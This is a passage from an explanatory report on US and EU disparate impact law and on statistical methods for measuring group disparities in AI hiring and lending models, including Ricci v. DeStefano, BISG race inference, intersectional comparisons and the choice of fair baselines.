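This shows that a gap can arise without bias by the decision-maker, but not how often that happens. The calculation also takes all five requirements as given. Duke Power required a diploma, and the difference in schooling between groups came from segregation. Still, the assumption that groups would get equal results without bias needs an argument, and monitoring tools that alert on any gap tend to rely on that assumption.

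### How a trigger becomes a target

The other main argument is about incentives. According to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), Andrea Lucas, whom President Trump appointed to chair the EEOC, contends that employers who expect a disparity to attract investigators will "manage" their numbers. Often the easiest way for them to do that is to change whom they hire.

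Test scoring provides a precedent. In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred job-seekers to employers, ranked people who took its aptitude test by percentile within their own racial group, so two people with identical answers could get different scores. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The same Act wrote liability for disparate impact into Title VII, so Congress evidently believed employers could be held liable for unequal effects without adjusting anyone's scores.

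A trigger can also penalise an employer for recruiting more widely, which supporters of triggers want. Suppose the employer in the screening example advertises more widely and 100 more women apply, of whom the model recommends 20. The number of women recommended rises from 152 to 172, but their selection rate falls from 38% to 34.4% and the impact ratio drops from 0.76 to 0.69. The 1978 Guidelines allowed for special recruiting programmes, but an automatic alert does so only if someone writes in the exception.

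Lucas told NPR that after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, a number of companies published their workforce figures and then began to hire, promote and interview partly by race or sex. Some, Lucas said, paid managers for hitting diversity targets. If that account is accurate, those companies broke the law as Lucas reads it. But it is weak evidence that measurement caused the change, because large companies had counted their workers by race and sex for the government since 1966, and the change Lucas describes followed public commitments made more than fifty years later.

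### Ricci v. DeStefano

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how an employer can face a lawsuit whichever way it responds to a disparity. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for firefighters who wanted to become lieutenants or captains. It had paid a consultancy $100,000 to design them, and the consultants had interviewed and observed officers at work to find out what the jobs required. The results were as follows:

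| Exam and group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 1.00 |
| Lieutenant, Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 |
| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | 1.00 |
| Captain, Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

Every ratio for Black and Hispanic candidates was far below four-fifths. Promotion went by rank, which made the result even starker. The ten candidates eligible for the eight lieutenant posts were all white. Of the nine eligible for the seven captain posts, seven were white and two were Hispanic. City officials feared that Black firefighters would sue for disparate impact. After five hearings, the city threw out the results and promoted nobody.

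Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued instead. One of them, Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had paid someone to read the textbooks onto tape so he could study them. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the city had discriminated against these candidates by rejecting the results because of the race of the people who did well, even though it promoted no one.

The majority allowed an employer to take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A low impact ratio falls well short of this, because a job-related test can be lawful despite a large gap. New Haven had evidence of the gap but little that the exams were faulty. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, thought there was good reason to doubt the exams. A long-standing union agreement set the written part at 60% of the score, and nobody had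 shown that this weighting picked better officers.

New Haven then certified the results, and a Black firefighter, Michael Briscoe, sued over how the exam's parts were weighted. He had the highest score of any lieutenant candidate on the oral part but ranked too low overall for promotion. In 2011 a federal appeals court let his disparate impact claim go ahead, although the Supreme Court had suggested that its ruling would protect the city from such claims.

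An employer that discards an AI screening model's ranking as soon as it sees a low impact ratio will have acted on race or sex without the evidence *Ricci* requires. The majority did allow employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. Developers often train models under a constraint that limits gaps in selection rates, as pymetrics did. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that counts as designing a test or as altering its results.

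### How the federal government adopted the view

In April 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to oppose disparate impact. The order combines the two arguments above, that disparate impact presumes unequal results come from discrimination and that it pushes businesses into racial balancing to protect themselves. It instructed agencies to make enforcing disparate impact their lowest priority and to begin repealing regulations that contain it. In September 2025, the EEOC started to close workers' complaints that rested only on disparate impact, which left those workers to sue on their own.

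Lending followed on 22 April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes the "effects test", credit law's version of disparate impact, from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule takes effect on 21 July. A lender still breaks the law if it declines women because of their sex or picks an input as a proxy for sex. But it no longer violates the regulation if its model declines far more women because of an input that has little to do with repayment, as long as nobody chose the input to produce that result.

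Federal courts have interpreted statutes for themselves since 2024 instead of deferring to agencies, so despite the rule, a rejected borrower could still argue that the Act itself covers unequal effects. The argument is harder to make than under Title VII, because Congress never explicitly wrote the theory into the credit law and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law includes it.

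In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded in a legal opinion that the Uniform Guidelines' framework for disparate impact and validation is inconsistent with Title VII, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Such an opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind courts. The government's personnel office dropped the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations on 31 July, though federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

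The EEOC also withdrew a protection for employers that tried to correct disparities. Its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action described when an employer could adopt a voluntary plan, and gave employers that followed them in good faith a defence if other employees sued. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that this defence ended when the withdrawal took effect on 6 July 2026. Employers that give anyone an advantage by race or sex now face greater legal risk than at any time in almost fifty years.

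On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2 to 1 to rescind the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList. This removes the agency's own guidance on when a gap counts as adverse impact and how an employer can justify a test. The government's regulatory agenda had projected that the change would take effect in January 2027, according to a National Law Review article published before the vote. The article also quotes the EEOC as saying the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

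The other vote ended the annual reports on workers' race and sex that companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 had filed since 1966. Claims Journal's *Agency Ends Requirement for Employers to Report Data on Worker Race, Sex* (2026) adds that unions, state and local governments and public schools no longer have to file their versions. Neither Claims Journal nor NPR gives an effective date. Lucas argued that the reports raised constitutional problems because they compelled employers to disclose data the government does not need. The commission would instead look for "actual employment practices and actual discrimination".

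These reports would not have exposed a biased screening model on their own. As Greene (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, they gave the number of men and women in ten broad job categories, and the number of workers of each race and ethnicity. They did not include applicants, scores or rejections, so investigators had to get selection rates from the employer's own records.

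### What remains of disparate impact law

Even if federal agencies stop enforcing disparate impact, private parties can still bring such claims in employment under Title VII, which agencies can't repeal. The larger threat to the theory may come from the courts. In *Ricci*, Justice Scalia wrote separately that the Supreme Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, since it can require employers to take account of race. The majority left that question open.

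The theory also still applies to housing, because the Supreme Court held five to four in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act covers unequal effects. Justice Kennedy, who wrote the majority opinions in both this case and *Ricci*, shared the worry that liability for statistics alone would lead to quotas, so he required claimants to identify a policy that causes the disparity. The Act covers home loans, so a bank may need to check its mortgage model for unjustified effects even if it has stopped checking its credit card model.

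Several states apply disparate impact theory under their own laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. New Jersey adopted disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated hiring tools, and California's employment law also covers unequal effects. Executive Order 14281 directed the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides such state laws. Unless a court rules that it does, companies that hire nationally still have much the same reason to compare selection rates.

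*Mobley v. Workday*, the most important private case over AI hiring, centres on a claim of age discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every employer turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. In 2024 the EEOC, then chaired by Burrows, filed a brief supporting his argument that federal discrimination law could apply to a vendor. That July, a federal court in California accepted a version of this argument, ruling that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the task of screening applicants.

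In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, so other applicants aged forty and over could join. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, so the number of eligible people could be very large. The court decided that these applicants had enough in common to proceed together, but not whether Workday's software disadvantages older people, which Workday denies.

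The case also depends on whether the age discrimination statute lets job applicants sue over disparate impact, which is unsettled. Two federal appeals courts, which together cover six states, have held that only employees can. Their rulings do not bind federal courts in California. If the Supreme Court adopted their reading, applicants would have no federal claim against a neutral screening model that rejects older people at a higher rate, and Mobley's age claim would fail regardless of the selection rates.

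### Finding unequal treatment without group figures

Critics of the December votes can reply that even someone who cares only about disparate treatment, and not disparate impact, needs group figures to detect that treatment. Employers rarely announce that they reject women, and a model's output seldom lists sex as a reason.

At the meeting, Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic commissioner, cited the commission's lawsuit against Allied Services, a waste company, for allegedly turning away qualified women who applied to drive garbage trucks. The company's annual reports showed about 50 employees and, over four years, one woman. "Erasing data won't erase discrimination," Kotagal said. "It will make it harder to prove." The company settled in April, so no court ruled on the allegation. Few women may have applied, but the figure gave investigators a reason to ask how many did and what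 happened to them.

Courts have long accepted this use of statistics. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government had to prove that a trucking company discriminated on purpose. Eight of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black, and it had hired all eight after the litigation began. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had proved intentional discrimination, relying on these numbers and more than forty accounts of individual mistreatment.

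Lucas replies that the EEOC can still subpoena demographic data once it opens an investigation. That works when someone already has grounds for suspicion, but a person rejected by a model usually has none, and group totals often provide them. Olson and Savage (2026) write in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the EEOC gets more than 88,000 complaints a year and has used the demographic reports to set priorities. Karla Gilbride, the agency's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that investigations would become slower and more laborious without the reports.

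Lucas's enforcement also relies on group data. WGAU reports that the commission has demanded extensive demographic figures from Nike and Harvard in investigations of alleged discrimination against white men and others. These demands are consistent with the position that data belong in targeted investigations, but they are hard to reconcile with any stronger claim that group comparisons reveal nothing about how an organisation treats individuals.

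The counterfactual test is a better option for opponents of group comparisons. It checks directly for unequal treatment, needs no information about any real applicant's race or sex, and produces no group totals for the employer to manage. An organisation persuaded by Lucas's arguments could run such tests every week without contradicting itself. But swapping names does not expose a proxy that someone chose to screen people out.

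### Measuring, investigating and adjusting

Much of the dispute comes from treating measuring (counting outputs by group), investigating (looking for the cause of a gap) and adjusting (changing the model or its results) as one act. The arguments from innocent causes and from *Ricci* are strong objections to adjusting as soon as a gap appears, but weak objections to measuring. If gaps have many possible causes, that is a reason to investigate first.

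The argument from incentives does apply to measurement, because a manager who sees the figures may act on them. Keeping the figures away from people who make hiring decisions reduces that risk. Lucas thinks that only a company's lawyers and personnel staff should know the race and sex of its workers. California, whose politics are very different, has had a similar safeguard since January 2026. It requires employers to store the demographic data they collect for its pay reports separately from personnel records, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC votes to scrap 60 year old workforce demographic reporting requirements*. Many companies intend to keep measuring anyway. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, told the EEOC that they would use the data to help comply with discrimination law.

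An investigation can also proceed without favouring anyone. Suppose the employer in the screening example investigates its gap and finds that the model penalises career breaks, although employees who took them perform as well as others. Removing that input for every applicant makes the model more accurate, benefits men as well as women who took breaks, and probably narrows the gap.

The 1991 Act makes it illegal for a US employer to lower the cut-off for women alone, even to equalise error rates. Withdrawing recommendations from 120 men to bring the ratio to 1 is no safer. An employer that removed the career-break input only because doing so raised the ratio might also have legal trouble, since Lucas told NPR that if race or sex motivates a decision even in part, "you're into unlawful territory". Its position would be much stronger if it had recorded, before making the change, that career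 breaks did not predict performance.

The 1991 ban on adjusting scores doesn't mention age, and in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) the Supreme Court held that federal law allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones. An employer that found an age penalty like the one Bone and colleagues measured could therefore correct it with fewer federal legal obstacles than a similar penalty by race or sex.

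## Which groups to compare and how membership is known

An organisation that compares outputs by group has to choose the groups and find out who belongs to each, and either step can hide a gap or create one. Comparing selection rates or error rates requires a group label for every applicant, but a counterfactual test does not. People who oppose acting on disparities also object that anyone who divides applicants into enough groups will eventually find one that did badly.

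### Categories for race, gender and age

A broad category can average away differences between the people in it. *FairLens* (2026) tested eight models that interpret images and used another model to judge whether their open-ended answers were biased. In hiring tasks, the judge found bias in 30.2% of one model's answers about Asian people and 35.2% of its answers about Indian people. The US census counts Indian people as Asian, so a monitor that used census categories would have produced a single figure somewhere between the two. (The order of the racial groups differed between models, so the result doesn't show which group generally fares worse.)

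Official categories also change. The US census has changed its definitions of race and ethnicity dozens of times since 1790 and will merge the two into one question from 2030 (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, *Imputing Race*, 2026). An organisation that expects to monitor for years should, if possible, keep people's original answers so that it can regroup them later.

The loan example in Red Hat's manual compares male-identifying applicants with everyone else. That puts women, non-binary people and anyone who left the question blank into one group, which would make the result hard to interpret at an agency like Barcelona Activa, where many records had no gender. Grouping non-binary applicants separately is more accurate, but the group may be too small to test. If they made up 1% of the 1,400 applicants in the screening example, there would be only 14, and changing one decision would move their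 selection rate by about seven percentage points.

Age has no natural categories at all. US law on age discrimination protects people aged 40 and over, so an employer might simply compare them with younger applicants. These numbers are invented:

| Age | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 40 | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| 40 and over | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| *of whom 40 to 54* | 300 | 132 | 44% |
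| *of whom 55 and over* | 100 | 28 | 28% |

Splitting applicants at age 40 shows no gap, although those aged 55 and over are selected much less often than slightly younger applicants. Treating age as a continuous variable avoids an arbitrary boundary, but a straight line fitted to these results could also miss the gap, because the selection rate rises before it falls. It is safer to record age in years and plot the selection rate across the whole age range before choosing bands.

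### When only a combination shows the gap

A model can treat women and men equally on average, and Black and white applicants equally on average, while rejecting most Black women. In this invented example, every total is 40%:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 12 of 60 (20%) | 108 of 240 (45%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| White | 108 of 240 (45%) | 228 of 600 (38%) | 336 of 840 (40%) |
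| Both races | 120 of 300 (40%) | 336 of 840 (40%) | 456 of 1,140 (40%) |

The impact ratio for Black women is 0.20 ÷ 0.45, or 0.44. Comparing them with all other applicants gives a z of about 3.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A monitor that checked sex and race only separately would find no disparity.

Researchers call comparisons across such combinations intersectional fairness, and *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) gives white women older than 60 as an example. An influential measure by Kearns and colleagues multiplies each group's distance from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. This keeps tiny groups from producing extreme results, but it also discounts serious harm to them. In the table, Black women are 20 points below the overall rate and white men only two, yet both groups score 1.05 points because Black women make up 5.3%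 of applicants and white men 52.6%. An organisation using this measure should also look at the unweighted gaps.

Combining traits quickly multiplies the number of groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that *n* yes-or-no traits produce 2ⁿ groups, so ten traits produce 1,024, and that an audit in Europe might have to cover several thousand. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands already make 40 groups, and the 1,400 applicants in the screening example would average 35 per group. Between two groups of that size, selection rates of 50% and 38% give a z of only about 1.0, and the gap would have to reach roughly 23 points to be statistically significant.

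Testing all 40 groups at the usual 5% level would also produce about two false alarms on average if the model treated everyone alike. This supports the objection that dividing people into enough groups will always turn up a disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that ignoring estimation error causes both false alarms and missed harms, and proposes tests that adapt to the size of each group. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on these tests with a measure that counts a group's gap only where it exceeds the uncertainty of the estimate.

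Better statistical methods can't make up for having data on only 35 people. An organisation can choose a few combinations of gender, race and age in advance, for a stated reason, and pool several months of results for each. For the rest, a counterfactual test is more practical, because a tester can present any number of applications as coming from an older Black woman, even if few such women apply.

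### Self-report and existing records

The obvious way to learn someone's group is to ask, and US federal guidelines prefer self-report for race. But many people never answer or are never asked, as in the pymetrics study. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite research showing that willingness to report race is related to economic circumstances. A comparison limited to people who answered may therefore misrepresent everyone else.

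Existing records can fill some gaps. For example, researchers have linked bank records to voter files that include self-reported race. Other records contain only an official's or employee's impression. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez describe a study of mortgages in which lenders were more likely to record a race that differed from the applicant's own answer when the two belonged to different racial groups.

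US credit law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but its regulations generally forbid them to ask about race except on mortgage applications. For car-loan and credit-card customers, lenders therefore mostly rely on estimates of race.

### Inferring race from a name and address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and others involved in US lending, many of whom called BISG the industry standard. The researchers traced its popularity partly to *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published its own procedure.

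BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone who shares a person's surname, then adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of this product over all races

The CFPB works through the example of someone named Smith in California:

| Group | Share of US Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | Estimate for a Smith in California |
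|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.61% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.37% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.54% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.65% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.83% |

The products sum to about 8.06%, and 1.34 ÷ 8.06 gives the 16.6% chance that this Smith is Black. The estimate is lower than the 22% for all Smiths because relatively few Black Americans live in California. In practice the CFPB uses a much smaller area, the census block group, whenever it can match the exact address.

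The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. It also counts Hispanic people of any race only as Hispanic, so a Black Hispanic applicant is not included in the Black total. About 10% of Americans have surnames too rare for the census list, and the CFPB left those people out.

To check the method, the CFPB applied it to 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race. Some analysts assign a person to a group only if the estimated probability is at least 80%. The CFPB's figures show how many people that rule would find:

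| Group | Applicants who reported it | Found with an 80% cut-off | Share found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 157,856 | 139,517 | 88% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 6,290 | 73% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 7,230 | 65% |
| Black | 11,871 | 4,630 | 39% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 248 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Multiracial | 741 | 0 | 0% |

The rule would miss most Black applicants, and 11% of the people it labelled Black had reported a different race or ethnicity. It is practically useless for Native American and multiracial applicants. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) describes a version that drops anyone who doesn't reach the cut-off for any group, which would exclude the Californian Smith. The CFPB instead used the probabilities directly, counting that Smith as 0.72 of a white applicant and 0.17 of a Black one. This gives better totals, but the measured gap between groups can still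 be wrong.

### How wrong labels shrink or inflate a gap

Suppose a lender approves 400 of 1,000 Black applicants and 600 of 1,000 white applicants, a gap of 20 points. The effect of mislabelling depends on which people get the wrong label (the numbers are again invented):

| Labels | Approval rate, labelled Black | Approval rate, labelled white | Measured gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All correct | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
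| 200 people in each group mislabelled at random | 44% | 56% | 12 points |
| 200 Black applicants, 140 of them approved, labelled white | 32.5% | 61.7% | 29 points |

Random errors make the groups look more alike, but BISG's errors aren't random. *STRATA* (2025) reports an error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters and cites research showing that the method often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. If those people are also more likely to get loans, removing them from the Black group makes its approval rate look lower than it is, as in the last row.

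Both effects can occur at once, so real data are needed to find out which is larger. In small-business lending, Greenwald and colleagues found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that BISG shrank the measured racial gap in loan approvals by 43%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives the gaps as 1.4 points with BISG and 2.3 points with an alternative that estimated race from photographs, a reduction of about 39%. The photograph-based estimates probably contained errors too.

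Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez tested seven methods against a better benchmark, 267,212 pandemic-relief loans to business owners who had reported their race. They used each method to estimate racial gaps in how often owners borrowed from online "fintech" lenders. One that adds first names to BISG overstated the gap between Hispanic and white owners by more than 40%, while NamePrism, which uses machine learning to classify names, understated it by about 30%. BISG and two other methods got the direction of the Hispanic–Asian gap wrong. The methods that classify individuals all counted too many white owners and too few Black ones. NamePrism estimated that 3% of owners were Black when 24% were.

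These errors may be larger than a lender's would be, because the data contained business addresses rather than home addresses. Earlier research on ride-hailing found that inferred race reliably showed the direction of a gap. But a small measured gap doesn't necessarily mean a small real one, and the method that infers individuals' race most accurately may not give the most accurate gap.

A correction called BIRDiE, introduced in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), does better in some cases. It reduced errors by up to 84% in tests on North Carolina voters. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. In the loan data, its estimates were close to the true gaps between white, Black and Hispanic owners but less accurate for gaps involving Asian owners. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez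 attribute this to the breadth of the Asian category, since an Asian surname often reveals a family's country of origin, and people of different origins have very different economic outcomes.

### Labels from faces and text

A label based on a photograph records how someone looks to an observer, which may differ from how that person identifies. The observer's impression is sometimes the better measure. An Airbnb host who discriminates by photograph can react only to the race they perceive, so it made sense for Airbnb to measure perceived race. Self-reported race is more suitable for a credit model that uses neither names nor photographs, because its outputs might instead reflect differences in income, address or schooling.

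People in generated images have no identity to report, so a monitor can use only their perceived race, gender and age. It helps to have several people label each image and to publish how often they disagree, because many of the labels behind a precise-looking total may be guesses.

Text often contains even fewer clues to group membership. A reference letter may reveal gender through pronouns but give no indication of race. Labelling models can also miss one group more than another, as they did with the White versions of CVs in the study by Keita and colleagues. If a monitor discards everyone whose group is unclear, it may compare only people with unusually strong cues.

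### Privacy law and the EU's 2026 amendment

Measuring bias requires the information that privacy law protects most closely. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin. The AI Act's exception for bias detection originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them.

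The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened this exception. It added Article 4a to the AI Act, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and both providers and users of other AI systems. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, as Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. These additional organisations may process sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. They must also meet six conditions:

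- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
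- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The GDPR's list of sensitive data, reproduced in the notes to the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. A company can therefore compare women with men, or older applicants with younger ones, under the ordinary rules for personal data. It has to pass the strict-necessity test once it adds ethnicity, even if only to look at a combined group such as older Black women. Inferring ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid the test, because the result is still information about a person's ethnic origin.

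The conditions fit some kinds of monitoring better than others. An employer that only wants to check for unequal treatment can use fictitious names, so it may struggle to show that it needs its applicants' ethnicity. An employer that compares selection rates has a stronger case for needing it. But deleting the data after correcting a bias makes it harder to recheck the same records later. Keeping anonymous group totals would partly solve this, though totals can't be regrouped. The ban on sharing also seems to prevent an employer from passing applicants' ethnicity to the vendor whose model it uses.

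The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected that the proposal made it easier to process sensitive data about people who already face discrimination, instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. The final text leaves bias checks optional for the organisations it newly covers. The EU's data protection authorities accepted the idea of a wider exception but, according to the National Law Review, wanted clear limits on its scope and strong safeguards.

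US lenders try to limit the risk by restricting who in the company can see demographic data. Many of the people Black and colleagues interviewed said only a separate compliance team could see it. This keeps race out of the model, but one engineer said developers received orders to change a model without seeing the analysis that had found the problem. Another lender gives developers a tool that reports bias without revealing anyone's race, and limits how often they can run it so they can't infer the data from repeated tests.

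### Why organisations check age less often

An engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders mostly test for race and sex, although US credit law also protects age. The engineer said firms were "not very interested" in testing for other traits because regulators seemed satisfied. This is one person's account, but it fits the wider finding that lenders do the work their examiners expect. Privacy law doesn't explain why age gets less attention than race. Age is easier to collect than race in Europe, and the US credit regulation that stops lenders asking about race and sex does not include age in the same ban.

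Hiring rules have also encouraged employers to leave age out of bias checks. The Uniform Guidelines excluded age, and New York City's audit law covers sex and race or ethnicity but not age. The law on job applicants' age claims is unsettled, which gives employers less reason to look for age disparities.

Research has a similar imbalance. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias and found that gender was studied most often. Race or ethnicity featured in 57 papers and age in 39. Researchers most often said they focused on gender because it was easy to study, as large datasets already had gender labels. Age is also harder to change on a test CV.

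There is little reason to think that age bias is rarer. In the hiring tasks in *FairLens*, the judge found bias in 21.5% of answers about older people and 15.8% of those about young people. That difference of 5.7 points compares with at most 3.0 points between racial groups. The figures depend on another model's judgement of what counts as bias, but older people also had higher rates in the legal and healthcare tasks. These results and the age penalty that Bone and colleagues found are good reasons to add age to any monitor that already covers sex. Many organisations already hold dates of birth and would need little else to do this.

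## What counts as a fair baseline

The screening model recommended 152 women, and whether that is too few depends on the baseline the employer chooses. The table shows how many women the model would have had to recommend to match each of six candidates. (The rates in the last two rows are invented.)

| Baseline | Women needed to match it | Actual result (152) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most-selected group: men's selection rate of 50% | 200 | 48 fewer |
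| Applicant pool: 29% women | 186 | 34 fewer |
| Qualified pool: 23% women | 150 | 2 more |
| General population: 50% women | 326 | 174 fewer |
| Recruiters the model replaced, who chose 35% of women | 140 | 12 more |
| The model's own past: 40% of women last year | 160 | 8 fewer |

The rows for the two pools and the population keep the total at 652 recommendations, while the other rows keep the men's results unchanged. An employer that picks its baseline after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the model look fair, so it should choose the baseline beforehand and record its reasons.

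### What each baseline assumes

The four-fifths rule compares every group with the most-selected one, which assumes that groups would do about equally well in a fair process. The comparison can also rest on a group whose high selection rate is due to chance. If the model recommended seven of the ten applicants in a small group, the men's 50% selection rate would give an impact ratio of only 0.71.

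The applicant pool is a natural baseline for judging the model alone, since it can select only from people who apply. But if the advertisement mostly reached men, or the company's reputation put women off, the women who never applied don't appear in the figures.

Comparing results with the general population includes those women. *Demographic Benchmarking* (Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez, 2025) proposes setting an expected share for each group before release, based for example on the active workforce, and comparing it with the group's share of the people the system affects. In the screening example, women fall from about half of the population to 29% of applicants and then to 23% of recommendations, so most of the drop happens before the model processes any applications. The comparison is useful to whoever writes the advertisements, but it is a poor standard for the model, which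 would have to recommend 326 of the 400 women when only 180 are qualified.

The qualified pool avoids that problem, and supporters of equal accuracy in effect use it as their baseline when they compare true positive rates. Using this pool means assuming that the employer's records of who is qualified are correct.

Comparing the model with the recruiters it replaced shows whether the change increased or reduced bias, provided both assessed similar applicants. The employer can ensure this by having the recruiters and the model assess the same applications for a few months, with neither given the other's results. A model that is less biased than the recruiters may still be biased.

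The easiest baseline to obtain is the system's own past outputs. Comparing new outputs with them is a good way to catch a faulty update, but it can't reveal a bias that was there from the start. Galdon Clavell and colleagues similarly warn that comparing live data with a model's training data is misleading if the training data was skewed.

### Adjusting for too little: Berkeley in 1973

Whichever baseline an organisation picks, someone will usually object that the groups differ in some legitimate way. The standard answer is to adjust for that difference by comparing people who are alike in that respect.

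In autumn 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the 4,321 women. An associate dean feared a lawsuit, and the university asked the statistician Peter Bickel to analyse the figures. (Textbooks often say that someone did sue, but the refsmmat report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) explains that nobody did.) Departments made their own admissions decisions, so Bickel and two colleagues compared men and women within each one. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest:

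| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |
| All six | 45% of 2,691 | 30% of 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. Their overall rate was lower than men's because 51% of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. This pattern, called Simpson's paradox, can also make pooled hiring figures misleading.

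To get a single adjusted figure, the analyst asks what each sex's admission rate would have been if men and women had applied to the same mix of departments:

adjusted rate = sum over departments of (the sex's admission rate × the department's share of all applicants)

By this calculation, the University of Pennsylvania gets 39% for men and 43% for women, so the 15-point gap against women becomes a four-point gap in their favour.

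Almost all of that four-point advantage comes from department A. Only 108 women applied there, but the formula weights their 82% admission rate by all 933 applicants. If each department is weighted by the number of women who applied to it, the admission rate is about 30% for both sexes. The figures are therefore good evidence that these departments didn't disfavour women overall, but weak evidence that they favoured them. Across the whole university, Bickel and his colleagues did find a small difference in women's favour.

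Adjusting for department can test whether admissions committees preferred men, but it hides why women chose subjects with fewer places. The refsmmat report suggests that humanities departments had less money to support graduate students than science and engineering departments did, and that women's earlier education had steered them towards different fields.

### Adjusting for too much

Suppose a company's model recommends employees for promotion, and one of its inputs is a manager's judgement of who has "high potential". These numbers are invented:

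| | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rated high potential | 84 of 120 (70%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Not rated high potential | 16 of 80 (20%) | 28 of 140 (20%) |
| All employees | 100 of 200 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

As at Berkeley, splitting the total shrinks a 15-point gap, and here the gap disappears. But if the women's work was just as good as the men's, and managers gave them the rating half as often because they were women, the rating carries that discrimination into the model. Adjusting for the rating then hides the discrimination that the monitor should find.

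The analyst can't distinguish these cases by arithmetic alone and has to know how each variable came about and whether it matters to the decision. The company can test the managers' ratings by comparing the later performance of men and women who received the same rating.

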